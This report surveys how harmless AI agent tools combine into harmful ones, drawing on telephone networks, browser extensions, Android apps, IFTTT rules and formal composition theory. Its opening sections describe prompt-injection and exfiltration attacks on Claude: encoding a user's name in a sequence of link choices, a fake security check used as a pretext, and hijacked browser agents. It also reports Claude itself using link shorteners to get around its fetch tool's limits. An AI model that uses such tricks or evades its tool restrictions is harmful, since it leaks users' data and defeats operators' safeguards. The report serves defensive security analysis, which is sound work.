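When the researcher Ayush Paul asked Claude to open an address with Paul's name added to it, the tool refused. But the tool could follow links on pages it had already opened, and a website's owner decides which links appear there. Paul built a site where each page had a link for every letter of the alphabet and one for the hyphen. Claude spelled out a name by following one link after another, and Paul could read it in the server's log of requests.

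Each choice among 27 links can convey log₂ 27, or about 4.8, bits of information. This is slow compared with email, but ten requests were enough to send "ayush-paul". Claude never wrote an address of its own and followed only permitted links. The private data was encoded in the order of the choices, so each address would have passed a check against the rules.

At first, Paul asked Claude to spell the name. Paul then needed a pretext to make the attack work on someone who had not made that request. Crude injected instructions worked unreliably, but a fake security check on a coffee shop's website succeeded. It claimed that AI assistants had to identify their users before entering. Claude gave away Paul's name, employer and home town, and the visible conversation showed no sign of it. No one else's data leaked.

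Willison (2026), in *How I tricked Claude into leaking your deepest, darkest secrets*, reports that Anthropic paid no reward because it said it had already found the problem internally. Anthropic then stopped the tool from following links found on pages it had fetched. This limits Claude's ability to browse on its own, but it stops the leak without relying on the model to recognise a trick.

Anthropic has not explained why it fixed this leak but not the one from February. One plausible reason is that the memory leak needed only Claude's built-in tools, so Anthropic could not say that the user had assembled the dangerous combination. The memory leak also had a narrow fix, whereas a comparable fix for Desktop Extensions would have meant restricting what users may do with tools they had chosen to install.

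### Agents inside the browser

An agent that operates a web browser can use any site the user is signed in to, so a single extension can give it access to the user's mail, documents and shopping accounts. Researchers published several attacks on such agents in the summer of 2026.

Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, reports that the firm Manifold Security found that one browser extension could misuse another. Anthropic's Claude for Chrome starts any of nine built-in tasks when the user clicks, but it did not check whether the click was real. Another extension in the same browser could fake the click and have Claude read the user's Gmail, Google Docs and Calendar. Manifold rated the problem as high severity, and as critical for users who had turned on the "Act without asking" mode, in which the reading happens silently. This is closer to the old browser forgery than to prompt injection,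 because the other extension fakes a user's click and does not have to deceive the model with text.

Researchers at the AI security company Zenity used hostile text in emails and posts on X to hijack Claude in Chrome and ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's browser, according to SecurityWeek's *Zero-Click AI Browser Hacking* (August 2026). They demonstrated that an attacker could take over accounts, carry out phishing and make purchases on Amazon without the user's authorisation. Zenity had reported its findings to Anthropic and OpenAI in late 2025 and early 2026, and SecurityWeek wrote that both products remained unpatched.

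Zahn (2026) reported in *Claude, Gemini, Comet* on 7 August that OpenAI would shut down its Atlas browser two days later. Zahn also warned users not to rely on the pop-up that asks for permission before an agent acts, because an attack on Claude had defeated that mode. The attack makes it harder to blame all of these problems on users who turn off permission prompts.

### Unintended actions without an attacker

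All the attacks from 2025 and 2026 began with someone who meant to cause a leak or an unauthorised action. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published in October, describes actions Claude took during testing and everyday internal work. These included submitting a sensitive form on a real website and getting around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee. Anthropic says the cases it has identified had minimal real-world impact.

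Most of these actions involved a single website or server, so they provide little evidence about combinations of installed tools. The closest case is Claude's use of link-shortening services to get around limits in its fetch tool, which combined a permitted tool with an outside service to do what the tool alone would not allow. Claude found this workaround without an attacker, whereas Paul had to build a deceptive website to get past a fetch tool's limits.

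## Browser extensions, phone apps and home automation compared

Engineers have dealt with harmful combinations of harmless parts for about forty years, in telephone networks, web browsers, phones and smart homes. Some of their methods also apply to AI agents, but others depend on properties that agents lack.

### Feature interaction in telephone networks

From the 1960s onwards, electronic exchanges let telephone companies add services such as call waiting, call forwarding and, later, call screening to ordinary lines. A service that worked well by itself could go wrong when a call involved another service, and in the 1980s engineers named this problem feature interaction.

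Suppose a parent sets the family's phone to block outgoing calls to a chat line. The screening service checks each number dialled against a list of blocked numbers. A friend of the family's teenager has forwarded all incoming calls to the same chat line. When the teenager dials the friend's number, the screening service allows the call because that number isn't on the list. The forwarding service then redirects the call to the chat line.

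Neither service is faulty. The screening service checks which number the caller dialled, but the parent cares about who answers. Checking the number is enough only if nothing changes the call's destination afterwards. The command tool that rejected forbidden words but ran a script another tool had written failed in much the same way.

If the network checked the blocked list again after forwarding, the friend's forwarding would fail for some callers, which the friend never agreed to, so someone has to decide which service takes priority. A telephone company could decide, because it ran the network and knew every service it sold. Calls also pass through a small number of defined states, such as dialling, ringing and connected, so engineers could model two services together and search for conflicts before launch. No one has the same control or knowledge of an agent's installed tools, because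 the user assembles them from suppliers who may never have heard of each other. A tool's result, unlike a call's state, can also contain any text.

### Firefox extensions that borrowed each other's powers

Browser extensions, like agent tools, come from many suppliers. Firefox's older extensions could read files, use the network and start programs with the full privileges of the browser. They also shared one namespace, the set of names that programs use to refer to functions and data. If a developer left a function global, meaning visible outside its own program, any other extension could call it. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, knew that two extensions might use the same name by accident and break each other. *CrossFire* (Buyukkayhan, Onarlioglu and colleagues, 2016) studied what an attacker could do with the shared namespace.

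Their attacker publishes an extension that contains no dangerous operations of its own. It calls a function in one popular extension to download a malicious program, then a function in another to run it. The popular extensions are the confused deputies. Let E be the set of installed extensions, C(e) the capabilities that extension e leaks through its global names, and A the capabilities an attack needs. The attack is possible if

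A ⊆ ⋃ C(e), taken over every e in E

This is close to the union rule that Wang and colleagues apply to agent skills. However, C(e) contains only what an extension leaks, so a careful author can make it empty. Agent tools exist to be called, so everything they can do goes into the union.

The team's analyser, also named CrossFire, traced paths from global names to sensitive operations. Of the ten most downloaded old-style extensions, all but Adblock Plus were exploitable. CrossFire raised 4,462 alerts across the top 2,000 extensions, but none for at least half of them. The researchers checked 351 alerts by hand in a random sample of 323 extensions and confirmed 255. Of the confirmed vulnerabilities, 169 gave access to the network and only 7 let an attacker run code. The team did not survey which extensions people install together, so it could not say how many users had the combination needed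 for a given attack, though it noted that one vulnerable extension is often enough.

To test Mozilla's review, the researchers submitted an extension of about 50 lines that checked web pages for coding errors. It also used NoScript, a popular security extension, to open a web address the researchers had chosen, which was harmless in the test. The extension passed both Mozilla's automated check and its full human review, the strictest available, without a security warning. One submission is too few to estimate how often the review fails, but the reviewers had little to find because the sensitive operation was in NoScript's code.

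Mozilla already had a newer framework, Jetpack, which built extensions from isolated modules that shared only what their authors explicitly exported. Buyukkayhan and colleagues found exploitable leaks in 5 of 1,028 Jetpack extensions. They examined the whole Jetpack collection rather than the most popular titles, so the result is not strictly comparable with the earlier nine out of ten, but isolation probably explains most of the drop. But an author can still export too much, and one of the five extensions exported a function that returned the contents of any file the caller named.

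Isolation also had drawbacks. Jetpack lacked some features that developers wanted, and in October 2014 only 12% of the top 2,000 extensions used it. Firefox stopped running the old extensions in November 2017.

### What Chrome's isolation stopped and what it left

Google's Chrome browser had started from a stricter design. In *Protecting Browsers from Extension Vulnerabilities*, Barth, Saxena and Boodman (2010) examined 25 popular Firefox extensions and found that 88% needed less than the full privileges they had. They proposed a system, which Chrome adopted, in which each extension has to declare the browser functions and websites it needs. An attacker who takes over the extension gets access only to those. The part of an extension that interacts with web pages has almost no privileges, and a separate core has the rest.

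Chrome also runs each extension's page scripts in an "isolated world". Boodman (2010) explains in *Academic paper on Chromium extensions* that each program can change a web page and see the changes others make, but programs cannot exchange references to each other's JavaScript objects. This closes the route that CrossFire exploited, because one extension can no longer call another's functions.

*An Evaluation of the Google Chrome Extension Security Architecture* (Carlini, Felt and Wagner, 2012) reviewed 100 Chrome extensions and found 70 vulnerabilities in 40 of them. Only three extensions had a flaw in the scripts that isolated worlds protect. Declared permissions significantly reduced the severity of half the flaws in extension cores. In 38% of extensions, developers had cancelled the benefit of dividing the extension into two parts, sometimes by accident.

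These results concern non-malicious extensions with bugs. Carlini and colleagues left out malicious extensions, which they thought needed quite different measures. Chrome also lists each extension's permissions separately at installation, so users don't see what two extensions could do together.

Browser extensions are isolated from one another but share the web page, so one can write text into a page and another can read it, with no function call between them. Isolation also did not prevent the 2026 attack on Claude for Chrome, in which another extension faked a user's click to use Claude's access to the user's mail.

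For an agent, the shared page is a better comparison than the shared namespace. The context window is like a page that every tool writes to and the model reads to choose its next step. Isolating the tools' code leaves this channel open. Claude Desktop Extensions lacked a browser-style sandbox, as LayerX correctly said, but sandboxing the calendar connector would not have stopped the malicious calendar event, because the connector only had to return text for the attack to work.

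### Android apps that lend or pool their permissions

Android isolates apps from one another and gives each its own permissions. Apps cooperate by sending messages called intents, and each app's manifest file declares which intents it accepts. *Permission Re-Delegation* (Felt, Wang and colleagues, 2011) showed how an app could use intents to borrow a permission the user had never given it.

Android's own Settings app had a component that turned Wi-Fi, Bluetooth and location tracking on or off when the user pressed a button. The button sent the component a message, but the component accepted the same message from any app. An app without the necessary permissions could therefore change these settings without the user seeing anything.

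Felt and colleagues surveyed 872 apps and found that 320, or 37%, had both permissions and an unprotected entry point, which put them at risk but did not prove they were flawed. To find real flaws, the team examined the phone's preinstalled apps. Of the 11 that were at risk, the team built working attacks on 5. The researchers doubted that developers would prevent such flaws unprompted, because the app whose permission is misused is not itself harmed. The author of an agent's file-reading tool has an equally weak incentive to prevent misuse, since the tool still works correctly when the agent sends the file to the wrong person.

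The team's defence, IPC Inspection, reduces an app's permissions after the app receives a message from a less privileged one. The Settings app could then no longer switch on Wi-Fi for an app that lacked permission to do so. IPC Inspection stopped every attack the team had found, though some apps would have to request more permissions to keep working.

This defence relies on Android being able to identify which app sent each message. An agent's host application can also identify which tool returned which text, but it cannot normally determine which text led the model to make a particular call. It could treat everything in the context as having influenced the call, but then the agent would lose most of its permissions after reading one email from a stranger.

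Apps can also pool their permissions. For example, one app can read the phone's location and pass it to another, which sends it over the internet. *COVERT* (Bagheri, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2015) traces both borrowing and pooling to Android's enforcement of permissions at the level of individual apps. According to UC Irvine's project page, the COVERT tool extracts a model of each app from its code and then determines whether a bundle of apps is safe to install together. Wang and colleagues later proposed the same shift for skills, from assessing each one separately to assessing the installed set.

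*MR-Droid* (Liu, Cai and colleagues) applied the idea to 11,996 popular free apps. It analyzed 13 million pairs in which one app could send a message that the other would accept, and rated 6 pairs as high risk for collusion and 169 as medium risk. The researchers confirmed by hand all 6 high-risk pairs and 14 of the medium-risk ones. They checked only ten of the remaining pairs, none of which colluded, so the 20 confirmed cases are a minimum.

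"Collusion" in this study does not imply bad intent. A book-reading app with at least 10 million installations had no permission to scan the local network and used a companion app from the same developer to do it. A developer might reasonably choose that design so that readers who don't need the scan never have to grant the permission. In another confirmed pair, which is harder to defend, a document-sharing app passed the user's name, email address and password to a second app from the same company without the user's knowledge.

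The number of leaks found between phone apps can depend more on how a leak is defined than on how many apps are studied. Bosu, Liu and colleagues (2017) analysed 100,206 apps from Google Play in *Collusive Data Leak and More*. They found 16,712 pairs in which the receiving app leaked data it had no permission to access, and another 6,783 in which it leaked data it was allowed to access. But most of these leaks ended in a log or a settings store on the phone. When they counted only leaks through web requests and text messages, the figures fell to 325 and 19.

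Many of the connections looked accidental. An app that lists prayer times put the user's location into a general-purpose message without naming a recipient, and 1,540 other apps could have accepted it. Bosu and colleagues said it was extremely hard to infer what the developers had intended. They checked ten pairs by hand and found that five of the receiving apps declared support for data their code could not process. These apps would crash or do nothing, so the leak would fail. Agents offer less of this accidental protection because the model can rewrite one tool's output in the form the next tool expects.

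### Home-automation rules that set each other off

IFTTT, short for "if this, then that", lets people connect online accounts and household devices with simple rules. Each rule has a trigger and an action, such as "if I take a photo, upload it to Flickr". Here the user chooses the connection, and no programmer has to anticipate it.

Surbatovich, Aljuraidan and colleagues (2017), in *Some Recipes Can Do More Than Spoil Your Appetite*, labelled every trigger and action by who could observe it and who could cause it. A rule violates secrecy if it carries information from a more private source to a more public destination. For example, a rule that uploads holiday photos may later publish a picture of the user's passport. A rule violates integrity if people the user doesn't trust can cause the trigger and so control an action that only the user should control. If a rule opens a window when the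 house gets hot, a burglar can open the window by disabling the air conditioning. About half of 19,323 published rules had at least one violation.

Rules can also form chains by accident, when one rule's action is another's trigger. Suppose one rule saves every email attachment to a cloud folder, and another posts each new file in that folder to a team's chat channel. Confidential attachments then go to the whole team, although the user never wrote a rule to send them there. IFTTT did not show users these chains. Surbatovich and colleagues estimated that for someone with 30 rules, at least two would form a chain on average, and that more than half of such chains included a potentially unsafe rule. Of the older systems, this is the most similar to an agent's accidental tool chain, because the user approved every part without anyone choosing the combination.

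*How Risky Are Real Users' IFTTT Applets?* (Cobb, Surbatovich and colleagues, 2020) examined 732 rules that 28 users had installed. Automated labelling flagged about 57% of them, in line with the earlier figure of one half. That figure looked much less alarming once the researchers considered each rule in context, including the title the user had given it.

| Finding | Share of all 732 rules |
| --- | --- |
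| Automated analysis flagged a possible violation | about 57% |
| Secrecy violation could realistically cause harm | just over 3% |
| Integrity violation posed a serious risk | 8.6% |

Much of the gap comes from facts the labels cannot include. For example, the 2017 analysis assumed that a cloud folder was shared with a group, so a rule that saves private files there looks like a leak even if only the user can open the folder.

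The later study recruited participants from home-automation forums and required them to install a browser extension that collected their rules. Reluctance to install it was the main reason people dropped out, so the most privacy-conscious users had probably left, and the mostly unworried responses of those who remained are weak evidence about users in general. This matters less for the harm figures, because the researchers assessed the rules themselves. But Cobb and colleagues judged rules one at a time, so their lower figures do not correct the earlier estimate about chains. They also found that many rules monitor family members, friends and neighbours who may not know about it, a harm that the labels missed.

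Analysers of agent skills also label each skill without information about how a particular person will use it. Their raw counts deserve the same suspicion until someone has checked a sample in context.

### How far the comparisons hold

| System | Who chooses the connection | Declared in advance? | Components isolated? | Same input, same result? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Telephone services | The network's rules, once subscribers switch services on | Each service is, but not every conflict | No, they act on the same call | Yes |
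| Old Firefox extensions | The author of the calling extension | No, but the call appears in its code | No | Yes |
| Chrome extensions | The extensions' authors | Permissions are, but not effects through a shared page | Yes, apart from shared pages and messages | Yes |
| Android apps | The sending app's developer, with Android or the user picking a receiver if none is named | Yes, accepted messages are in the manifest | Yes, apart from messages and shared storage | Yes, with the same apps installed and the same choice of receiver |
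| IFTTT rules | The user within a rule, nobody between rules | Rules are, chains are not | Partly, since rules can act on the same account | Yes, if accounts and devices are in the same state |
| Agent tools | The model, during the run | Tools are, connections are not | Often not, since their results share a context | Not reliably |

The main difference is that a language model connects tools based on the meaning of their descriptions and results. Android analysts can compare the messages one app sends with those another accepts. In MR-Droid's data, an app had a possible link to 1,185 others on average, about a tenth of the total, so the researchers could exclude the remaining pairs. Agent tools also declare their inputs, but an input that accepts text accepts nearly any text, so comparing interfaces rules out very few pairs of tools.

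This was already true of ChatGPT's plugins. *LLM Platform Security* (Iqbal, Kohno and Roesner, 2023) describes how the model could even send a plugin details that were not in the user's prompt, such as the user's country. It also warns that a model could interpret a plugin's description too broadly or too narrowly. An Android manifest can also be too broad, as the prayer-times case shows, but an analyst can list every app that matches it.

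An analyst without a list of real connections may raise too many alarms as well as miss dangers. Liu and colleagues note that ComDroid, an earlier tool that examined Android apps one at a time, reported more than 97% of them as vulnerable. It could detect that an app sent a message carelessly, but not whether any real app would receive it. Someone who examines agent tools before they run has a similar problem, even when examining them in pairs, because the tools themselves don't determine whether the model will connect them.

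Repeated tests are also less conclusive for agents. Wang and colleagues contrast Android, where a deterministic operating system delivers messages according to the manifests, with an agent, where whether it follows a chain varies with the prompt and the model. If Settings ignores a forged message once, it will keep ignoring that message unless something on the phone changes. An agent that refuses a chain once may follow it on the next run, or after the host application switches models, even with the same tools installed. This variation can also prevent harm, because a model may decline to pass on a dangerous message that Android would deliver whenever the declarations match.

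## Why the safety of each part does not prove the safety of the whole

A proof of safety would be better than tests of an agent, because test results vary from run to run. But the simplest approach, proving that each tool is safe by itself, does not prove that the installed set is safe. Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, demonstrates this formally with three capabilities and one rule. Computer security researchers found a related problem in the 1980s and worked out which guarantees still hold when someone connects two secure systems.

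### Capability rules and closure

Spera describes a system by its capabilities and a list of rules of the form "these capabilities together yield that one". In an example about booking a trip to Paris, an agent can find the best price only if it has all three of the traveller's profile, a flight search and a hotel search.

An ordinary graph, made of dots joined by arrows, cannot show this directly, because an arrow from "flight search" to "best price" would mean that the flight search alone is enough. Spera therefore uses a directed hypergraph, in which one arrow can start from several dots. A capability hypergraph consists of a set of capabilities and a set of such arrows. Each arrow is a rule S → T, meaning that an agent with every capability in S also has every capability in T.

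The closure of a set A, written cl(A), is everything an agent can reach from A by applying the rules until nothing new appears:

1. Start with the capabilities in A.
2. Find every rule whose inputs are all in the set, and add its outputs.
3. Repeat step 2 until a round adds nothing.

The procedure always stops because the number of capabilities is finite. In the Paris example, the agent starts with two capabilities and has all twelve after five rounds.

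A smaller example is easy to compute by hand. It has three capabilities (read private files, send over the network, leak private files) and one rule:

{read, send} → {leak}

An agent that can only read gains nothing, because the rule also needs sending. The same goes for an agent that can only send. With both, the rule applies:

cl({read}) = {read}
cl({send}) = {send}
cl({read, send}) = {read, send, leak}

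### Two safe sets with an unsafe union

Let F be the set of forbidden capabilities, and call a set A safe if cl(A) contains nothing from F. Spera's theorem is that two safe sets can have an unsafe union. The example above proves it, because if leaking is forbidden, {read} and {send} are each safe but {read, send} is not.

Two safe sets of capabilities can combine into an unsafe one because some rules require several capabilities at once. If every rule had a single input, an agent could reach a capability from A and B together only through a chain of steps starting in one of them. Then cl(A ∪ B) = cl(A) ∪ cl(B), and combining two safe sets would always give a safe one.

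Spera describes the failure as invisible to "pairwise" models, which here means graphs with single-input arrows. It does not mean that checking tools two at a time would miss the problem. A check of all pairs would catch this example, but it would miss others. Take an agent with a tool that reads private files, a tool that writes files, and a tool that runs a short list of approved commands. Suppose these rules hold:

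{write files, run approved commands} → {run a new program}
{run a new program} → {send over the network}
{read private files, send over the network} → {leak}

In the first round the agent gains the ability to run a new program, in the second it gains network access, and in the third it can leak the files. If any one of the three tools were missing, it could not leak them. Every pair of tools is therefore safe, but all three together are unsafe, even though no rule has more than two inputs. A policy that forbids reading and sending together would also allow these installed tools if it were applied only to what each tool declares, since none of them declares network access.

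### Minimal unsafe sets and the cost of finding them

A minimal unsafe set is an unsafe set that becomes safe when any one member is removed. In the example with one rule, {read, send} is minimal. So is {leak}, because an agent that starts with the forbidden capability needs no rule to reach it.

Adding a capability never shrinks a closure, so every subset of a safe set is safe, and every unsafe set contains a minimal unsafe set. Given a complete list of minimal unsafe sets, a program could therefore judge an agent, or several agents working together, just by checking whether their combined capabilities include any set on the list.

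A program can compute one closure quickly. It keeps a counter of each rule's missing inputs. When a capability becomes available, the program lowers the counter of each rule that needs it, and a rule applies when its counter reaches zero. For n capabilities and m rules with at most k inputs each, the work grows in proportion to n + mk. With 1,000 capabilities and 5,000 rules of up to three inputs, that is about 16,000 basic steps, which a computer finishes in a fraction of a second.

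Spera also states that deciding whether a given set is a minimal unsafe set is coNP-complete, but this cannot be right unless P equals NP, which most computer scientists doubt. Problems in the class coNP have a short, checkable proof whenever the answer is no. The coNP-complete problems are the hardest in the class, and nobody knows a fast method for any of them. By Spera's own definition, however, a program can test a set B by computing the closure of B and then the closure of B without each member in turn. For a set of ten capabilities, that takes eleven closures, each of them fast.

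The difficulty is that there can be very many minimal unsafe sets. Suppose a forbidden action has ten requirements, and each has its own two tools, either of which can meet it. A minimal unsafe set contains exactly one tool for each requirement, so these 20 tools contain 2¹⁰ = 1,024 such sets. With 30 requirements and 60 tools, there are more than a billion.

This matters more to a marketplace than to a user. A marketplace might want the whole list in advance so it can warn customers about any unsafe combination they might assemble. A user has only one installed set, and computing the closure of that set is enough to judge it.

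### Joint dependencies in benchmark runs

Spera found at least one rule with several inputs in 383 of 900 recorded task runs (42.6%) from two public benchmarks, which suggests that real tasks often need such rules. The share was 47.4% in ToolBench, which contains runs of agents using several tools, and 36.5% in TaskBench, which breaks tasks into steps and labels the dependencies between them.

These are mostly ordinary dependencies, such as the one between a flight search and a hotel search, so the figure does not mean that 42.6% of runs were dangerous. Spera similarly writes that the results do not show that any safety incident occurred. For ToolBench, an automatic rule inferred the dependencies and could have overcounted or undercounted them, although two people who checked a tenth of the runs by hand agreed well with each other. Spera planned to repeat the count on two more benchmarks,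 but the paper's results table lists both as pending.

A second paper, *Capability Safety as Datalog* (Spera, 2026), gives the same 42.6%, with the same margin of error, but describes it as a share of sessions in a telecom company's system with twelve capabilities, which conflicts with the first paper's description. The papers also describe a figure of 38.2% differently. In the first, it is the share of runs with joint dependencies in which a simple planner started a step before all its inputs were ready. In the second, it is the share in which two safe sets combined into an unsafe one, a much more serious event. Until someone repeats the count, it is safer to conclude only that joint dependencies are common in tasks that use several tools.

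### The same theorem in Datalog

The second paper's main contribution is a translation. Datalog is a language for writing rules over a database, and each arrow in a capability hypergraph becomes one Datalog rule:

has(read) and has(send) ⇒ has(leak)

The theorem then needs only a rule with two conditions. A database containing only one of the conditions does not yield the conclusion, but merging it with a database containing the other does. Spera gives an example from customer service in which a billing agent and a payment agent are each safe, but together reach a state that the payment card industry's security standard forbids. Two capabilities, one from each agent, are enough to cause this.

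The translation makes decades of database research available, though it gives no new reason to believe the theorem. When someone adds a tool, existing methods can update the affected conclusions without recomputing the rest. They can also record which starting capabilities led to a forbidden one, so an auditor can see the reason for the verdict.

Translating the model into Datalog makes its limits easier to state. In this form of Datalog, adding a fact can never cancel a conclusion. In the model, therefore, adding a tool can never make an installed set safer, even if the tool is a filter that blocks outgoing secrets. Representing the filter would require changing the rules. Spera lists three cases the translation does not cover: capabilities that an administrator can revoke, rules that apply only with some probability, and capabilities whose meaning depends on context.

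### How much the theorem establishes

Spera concedes that the counterexample is deliberately minimal and that the phenomenon is "not a new mathematical observation". Security researchers have studied for decades how an intruder can combine privileges. Spera claims novelty for stating the problem precisely for AI agents and building an audit method on it.

Some of Spera's other results are unsound. Spera claims that capabilities bring diminishing returns, meaning that adding one to a larger set never unlocks more than adding it to a smaller one. The example with one rule contradicts this, because adding "send" to an empty set gives one capability, while adding it to {read} gives both "send" and the capability that the two produce together. A guarantee for choosing capabilities one at a time depends on this claim. A lemma behind the audit method fails on the same example. Under the lemma, any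 capability that an agent can safely add is the only missing input of some rule, but an agent with no capabilities can safely add file reading while the only rule is missing two inputs. These errors don't affect the central theorem, which anyone can check by hand.

Spera works at Minerva CQ, a California company, and the paper notes that a provisional patent protects its methods. This commercial interest is a reason to treat the claims about the audit method more carefully than the theorem, which cannot be sold.

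Applying the theorem to a real agent raises other problems. Someone has to write the rules, and the closure will miss any capability that depends on a missing rule. For example, if nobody thought of the rule that turns file writing and approved commands into a new program, the closure will omit the leak and the installed set will look safe.

The model also assumes that once an agent gains a capability, it keeps it and can use it any number of times. A real permission may expire or cover a single use. The advice after the GitHub leak was to limit an agent to one repository per session, which works because the agent loses access to the private repository before it can write to the public one. An analysis using the model would still find a leak in this setup. It would also find one for a tool that reads only published documents, unless the rules distinguish public files from private ones. Such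 false alarms are acceptable in a method meant to miss nothing, but they make an "unsafe" result weaker evidence than a "safe" result based on a complete list of rules.

An unsafe verdict shows only that a route to the forbidden capability exists, not how likely agents are to take it.

### Guarantees that survive connection

Spera writes that better component design cannot patch the failure, which is true if the rules stay fixed and each part has to pass only the same simple test. A stronger requirement for each part can rule out the failure. For example, if no tool can send data and no rule yields that ability, then no combination of those tools can send data. But this requirement also prevents the system from sending email. Researchers on information flow have looked for guarantees that hold when parts are combined and still let the system do something useful.

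Noninterference requires that secret activity not affect what an outsider can observe. *Noninterference and the composability of security properties* (McCullough, 1988) showed that connecting systems that each meet this requirement can produce a system that violates it.

For example, two components, A and B, send and receive secret messages. On a signal, each publicly announces whether the total number of messages it has sent and received is odd or even. Each sends its own messages at random, so an outsider who hears "odd" learns nothing about what the component received. The two are then connected so that each sends all its messages to the other, while A can also receive secret messages from elsewhere. Each message between them adds one to both totals, so if A announces "odd" and B announces "even", the outsider knows that A received a secret message from elsewhere.

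Neither component gained a new capability, so a capability hypergraph could easily miss this leak. The leak is closer to the expense report example, where combining results that were harmless separately exposed a job search.

The leak depends on B's messages returning to A as feedback. If B sent them somewhere else, the random number of messages would hide the difference. Zakinthinos and Lee (1995) proved McCullough's conjecture that noninterference survives composition without feedback, and showed how to connect systems with feedback while preserving it.

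Other kinds of guarantee are easier to combine. Computer scientists use "safety property" in a narrow sense for a requirement that something bad never happens in a run, such as a tool writing outside its own folder. A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens. Mantel (2002) explains in *On the Composition of Secure Systems* that general theories exist for combining components with these two kinds of property. An engineer can use them to work out from the components' specifications, including their assumptions about their surroundings, whether the combined system meets its own specification.

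Nobody can judge confidentiality from a single run, because it depends on what else could have happened. *A General Theory of Composition for Trace Sets* (McLean, 1994) shows this with a system that can behave in every possible way. The system reveals nothing, because any public output could accompany any secret input. Removing every run except those in which the public output repeats the secret input produces a system that leaks every secret input, even though each remaining run was also possible in the secure system.

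Some confidentiality properties still hold when systems are connected. The table gives McLean's results for connecting two systems that both have a given property, and the result for restrictiveness from *A hookup theorem for multilevel security* (McCullough, 1990).

| Property of each system | What it requires | Survives one-way connection? | Survives feedback? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Separability | Any possible public behaviour can occur alongside any possible secret behaviour | Yes | Yes |
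| Noninference | Deleting all secret activity from a possible run leaves another possible run | Yes | Yes |
| Generalised noninterference | Public activity is independent of secret inputs | Yes | Not in general |
| Restrictiveness | A particular limit on what users can infer about secrets | Yes | Yes |

The properties that survive feedback have drawbacks. *Expressing Security Properties Using Selective Interleaving Functions* describes separability as certainly secure but unrealistic to expect in practice. For an AI agent, separability would mean running two agents, one with the private data and one with the public channel, with nothing passing between them in either direction. Noninference is easier to satisfy in some systems, but McLean notes it can let secret inputs influence public output.

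These theorems are also hard to apply to agents. Feedback is normal in an agent, because every tool's result returns to the same model, which then calls more tools. The model is also one of the connected components, so someone would have to prove the property for the model as well as the tools. In *A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents*, Acharya and Gupta (2026) list the preservation of security under composition as an open problem for MCP tools. They say existing methods from cryptographic protocols do not directly apply, because the tools have natural-language interfaces and the model's behaviour varies.

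A formal definition can permit the unsafe combinations it is meant to prevent, as Acharya and Gupta's own framework shows. One of its properties, privilege boundedness, limits an agent's permissions to those the agent has been granted and those its active tools declare. Acharya and Gupta say this defends against chains such as reading a file and then emailing it. But their formula takes the union of the active tools' permissions, so an agent with both a file-reading tool and an email tool active can leak the file without exceeding the limit. A separate property, which forbids private data from flowing to a less trusted destination, would exclude the leak.

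A more promising approach is to prove something about the tools that holds whatever the agent does. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (October 2026) gives conditions for this. It proves that if a tool is isolated, even a hostile agent cannot give it any effect that it lacks in reference runs, so guarantees that hold in those runs hold for every agent. Isolation is sufficient but not necessary. An agent may keep direct access to a service or shared record if the model of the system covers every effect the agent could have through that access, and every such effect preserves the required property.

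The command tool that rejected forbidden words fails both conditions. Another tool could change the files it ran, so it was not isolated, and its check did not cover the contents of those files. Meeting the conditions for that pair of tools would require protecting the files or examining them before running them. Covering every possible effect is much harder for tools that accept free text and act on the open internet.

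### The number of combinations

Without a guarantee that individually safe tools are safe together, someone has to examine the combinations, and their number grows quickly. Twenty tools form 190 pairs (20 × 19 / 2) and 1,140 triples (20 × 19 × 18 / 6).

| Tools | Pairs | Triples | Triples, counting each order separately |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 45 | 120 | 720 |
| 20 | 190 | 1,140 | 6,840 |
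| 50 | 1,225 | 19,600 | 117,600 |
| 100 | 4,950 | 161,700 | 970,200 |

Order matters in a chain, since writing a file and then running it is different from running it first. An agent can also call the same tool twice. Xie and colleagues therefore estimate that the number of possible paths of length k grows roughly as nᵏ, where n is the number of skills. The 58 tools in Anthropic's example of five MCP servers can form 30,856 sets of three different tools, even ignoring order.

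These numbers are a problem mainly for people who test behaviour. Ten trial runs for each triple of 20 tools would take 11,400 runs, and the results might change with the next model. Computing a closure does not require checking each combination, so it can handle far larger sets of tools, but it shows only whether a harmful route exists.

### From possible chains to likely ones

Path risk, r = a × q, adds likelihood. Suppose a company's support agent summarises 1,000 customer complaints. In 50 cases it follows the chain and copies the customer's details into a message to a chat channel, so a = 0.05. In 10 of those 50 cases outsiders can read the channel and the chain does harm, so q = 0.2. The path risk is then

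r = 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.01

or 10 harmful messages in 1,000 tasks. The company could halve the risk by making the agent copy details half as often, or by closing half of the exposed channels.

Both probabilities are specific to a task. Xie and colleagues define the connections between skills separately for each context, because two skills may be unrelated in one task and form a chain in another. For example, a tool that lists files and a tool that writes reports form a chain when someone asks for a report on the files. A value of r measured on customer complaints may therefore be useless for invoices.

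The sum of the risks of all chains in an installed set is an upper bound on the probability that at least one chain does harm, however the chains depend on one another. But if each of the 190 pairs from 20 tools forms one chain with r = 0.01, the sum is 1.9, and the bound gives no information because no probability exceeds 1. The sum is also the expected number of harmful chains per task, but the same average could come from a few tasks with many harmful chains or from many tasks with one or two.

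Xie and colleagues use a different formula for N paths with average risk r:

R = 1 − (1 − r)ᴺ

With r = 0.01 and N = 190, the formula gives about an 85% chance that at least one chain causes harm. This is exact if the chains succeed or fail independently, but Xie and colleagues do not claim that they do, and call the formula a "risk-accounting approximation". Real chains often share a cause. If all 190 caused harm exactly when the agent obeyed the same hostile email, the probability of harm would be only 1%. The combined risk of 190 chains with a 1% risk each can therefore be anywhere from 1% to 100%, depending on how the chains are related.

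The bound becomes useful when most chains can be ruled out. If a closure showed that only five of the 190 pairs could reach a forbidden capability, the sum would fall to 5 × 0.01 = 0.05, so the chance of harm from pairs would be at most 5%. That figure would hold only if the rules covered every way the other 185 pairs could do harm.

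## Finding dangerous combinations by static analysis

The capability rules in the previous section are useful only if someone knows what each tool can do. Static analysis, which examines software without running it, can find this out before an agent starts. An analyser reads the tools' descriptions, their code or both, and searches for combinations that a policy forbids.

Static analysis can flag harmless combinations and miss dangerous ones. Researchers can estimate its precision, the share of its reports that are correct, by checking a sample of them. Recall, the share of all dangerous combinations that it reports, is much harder to measure for agents because nobody has a complete list of those combinations.

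### Labelling capabilities and checking pairs

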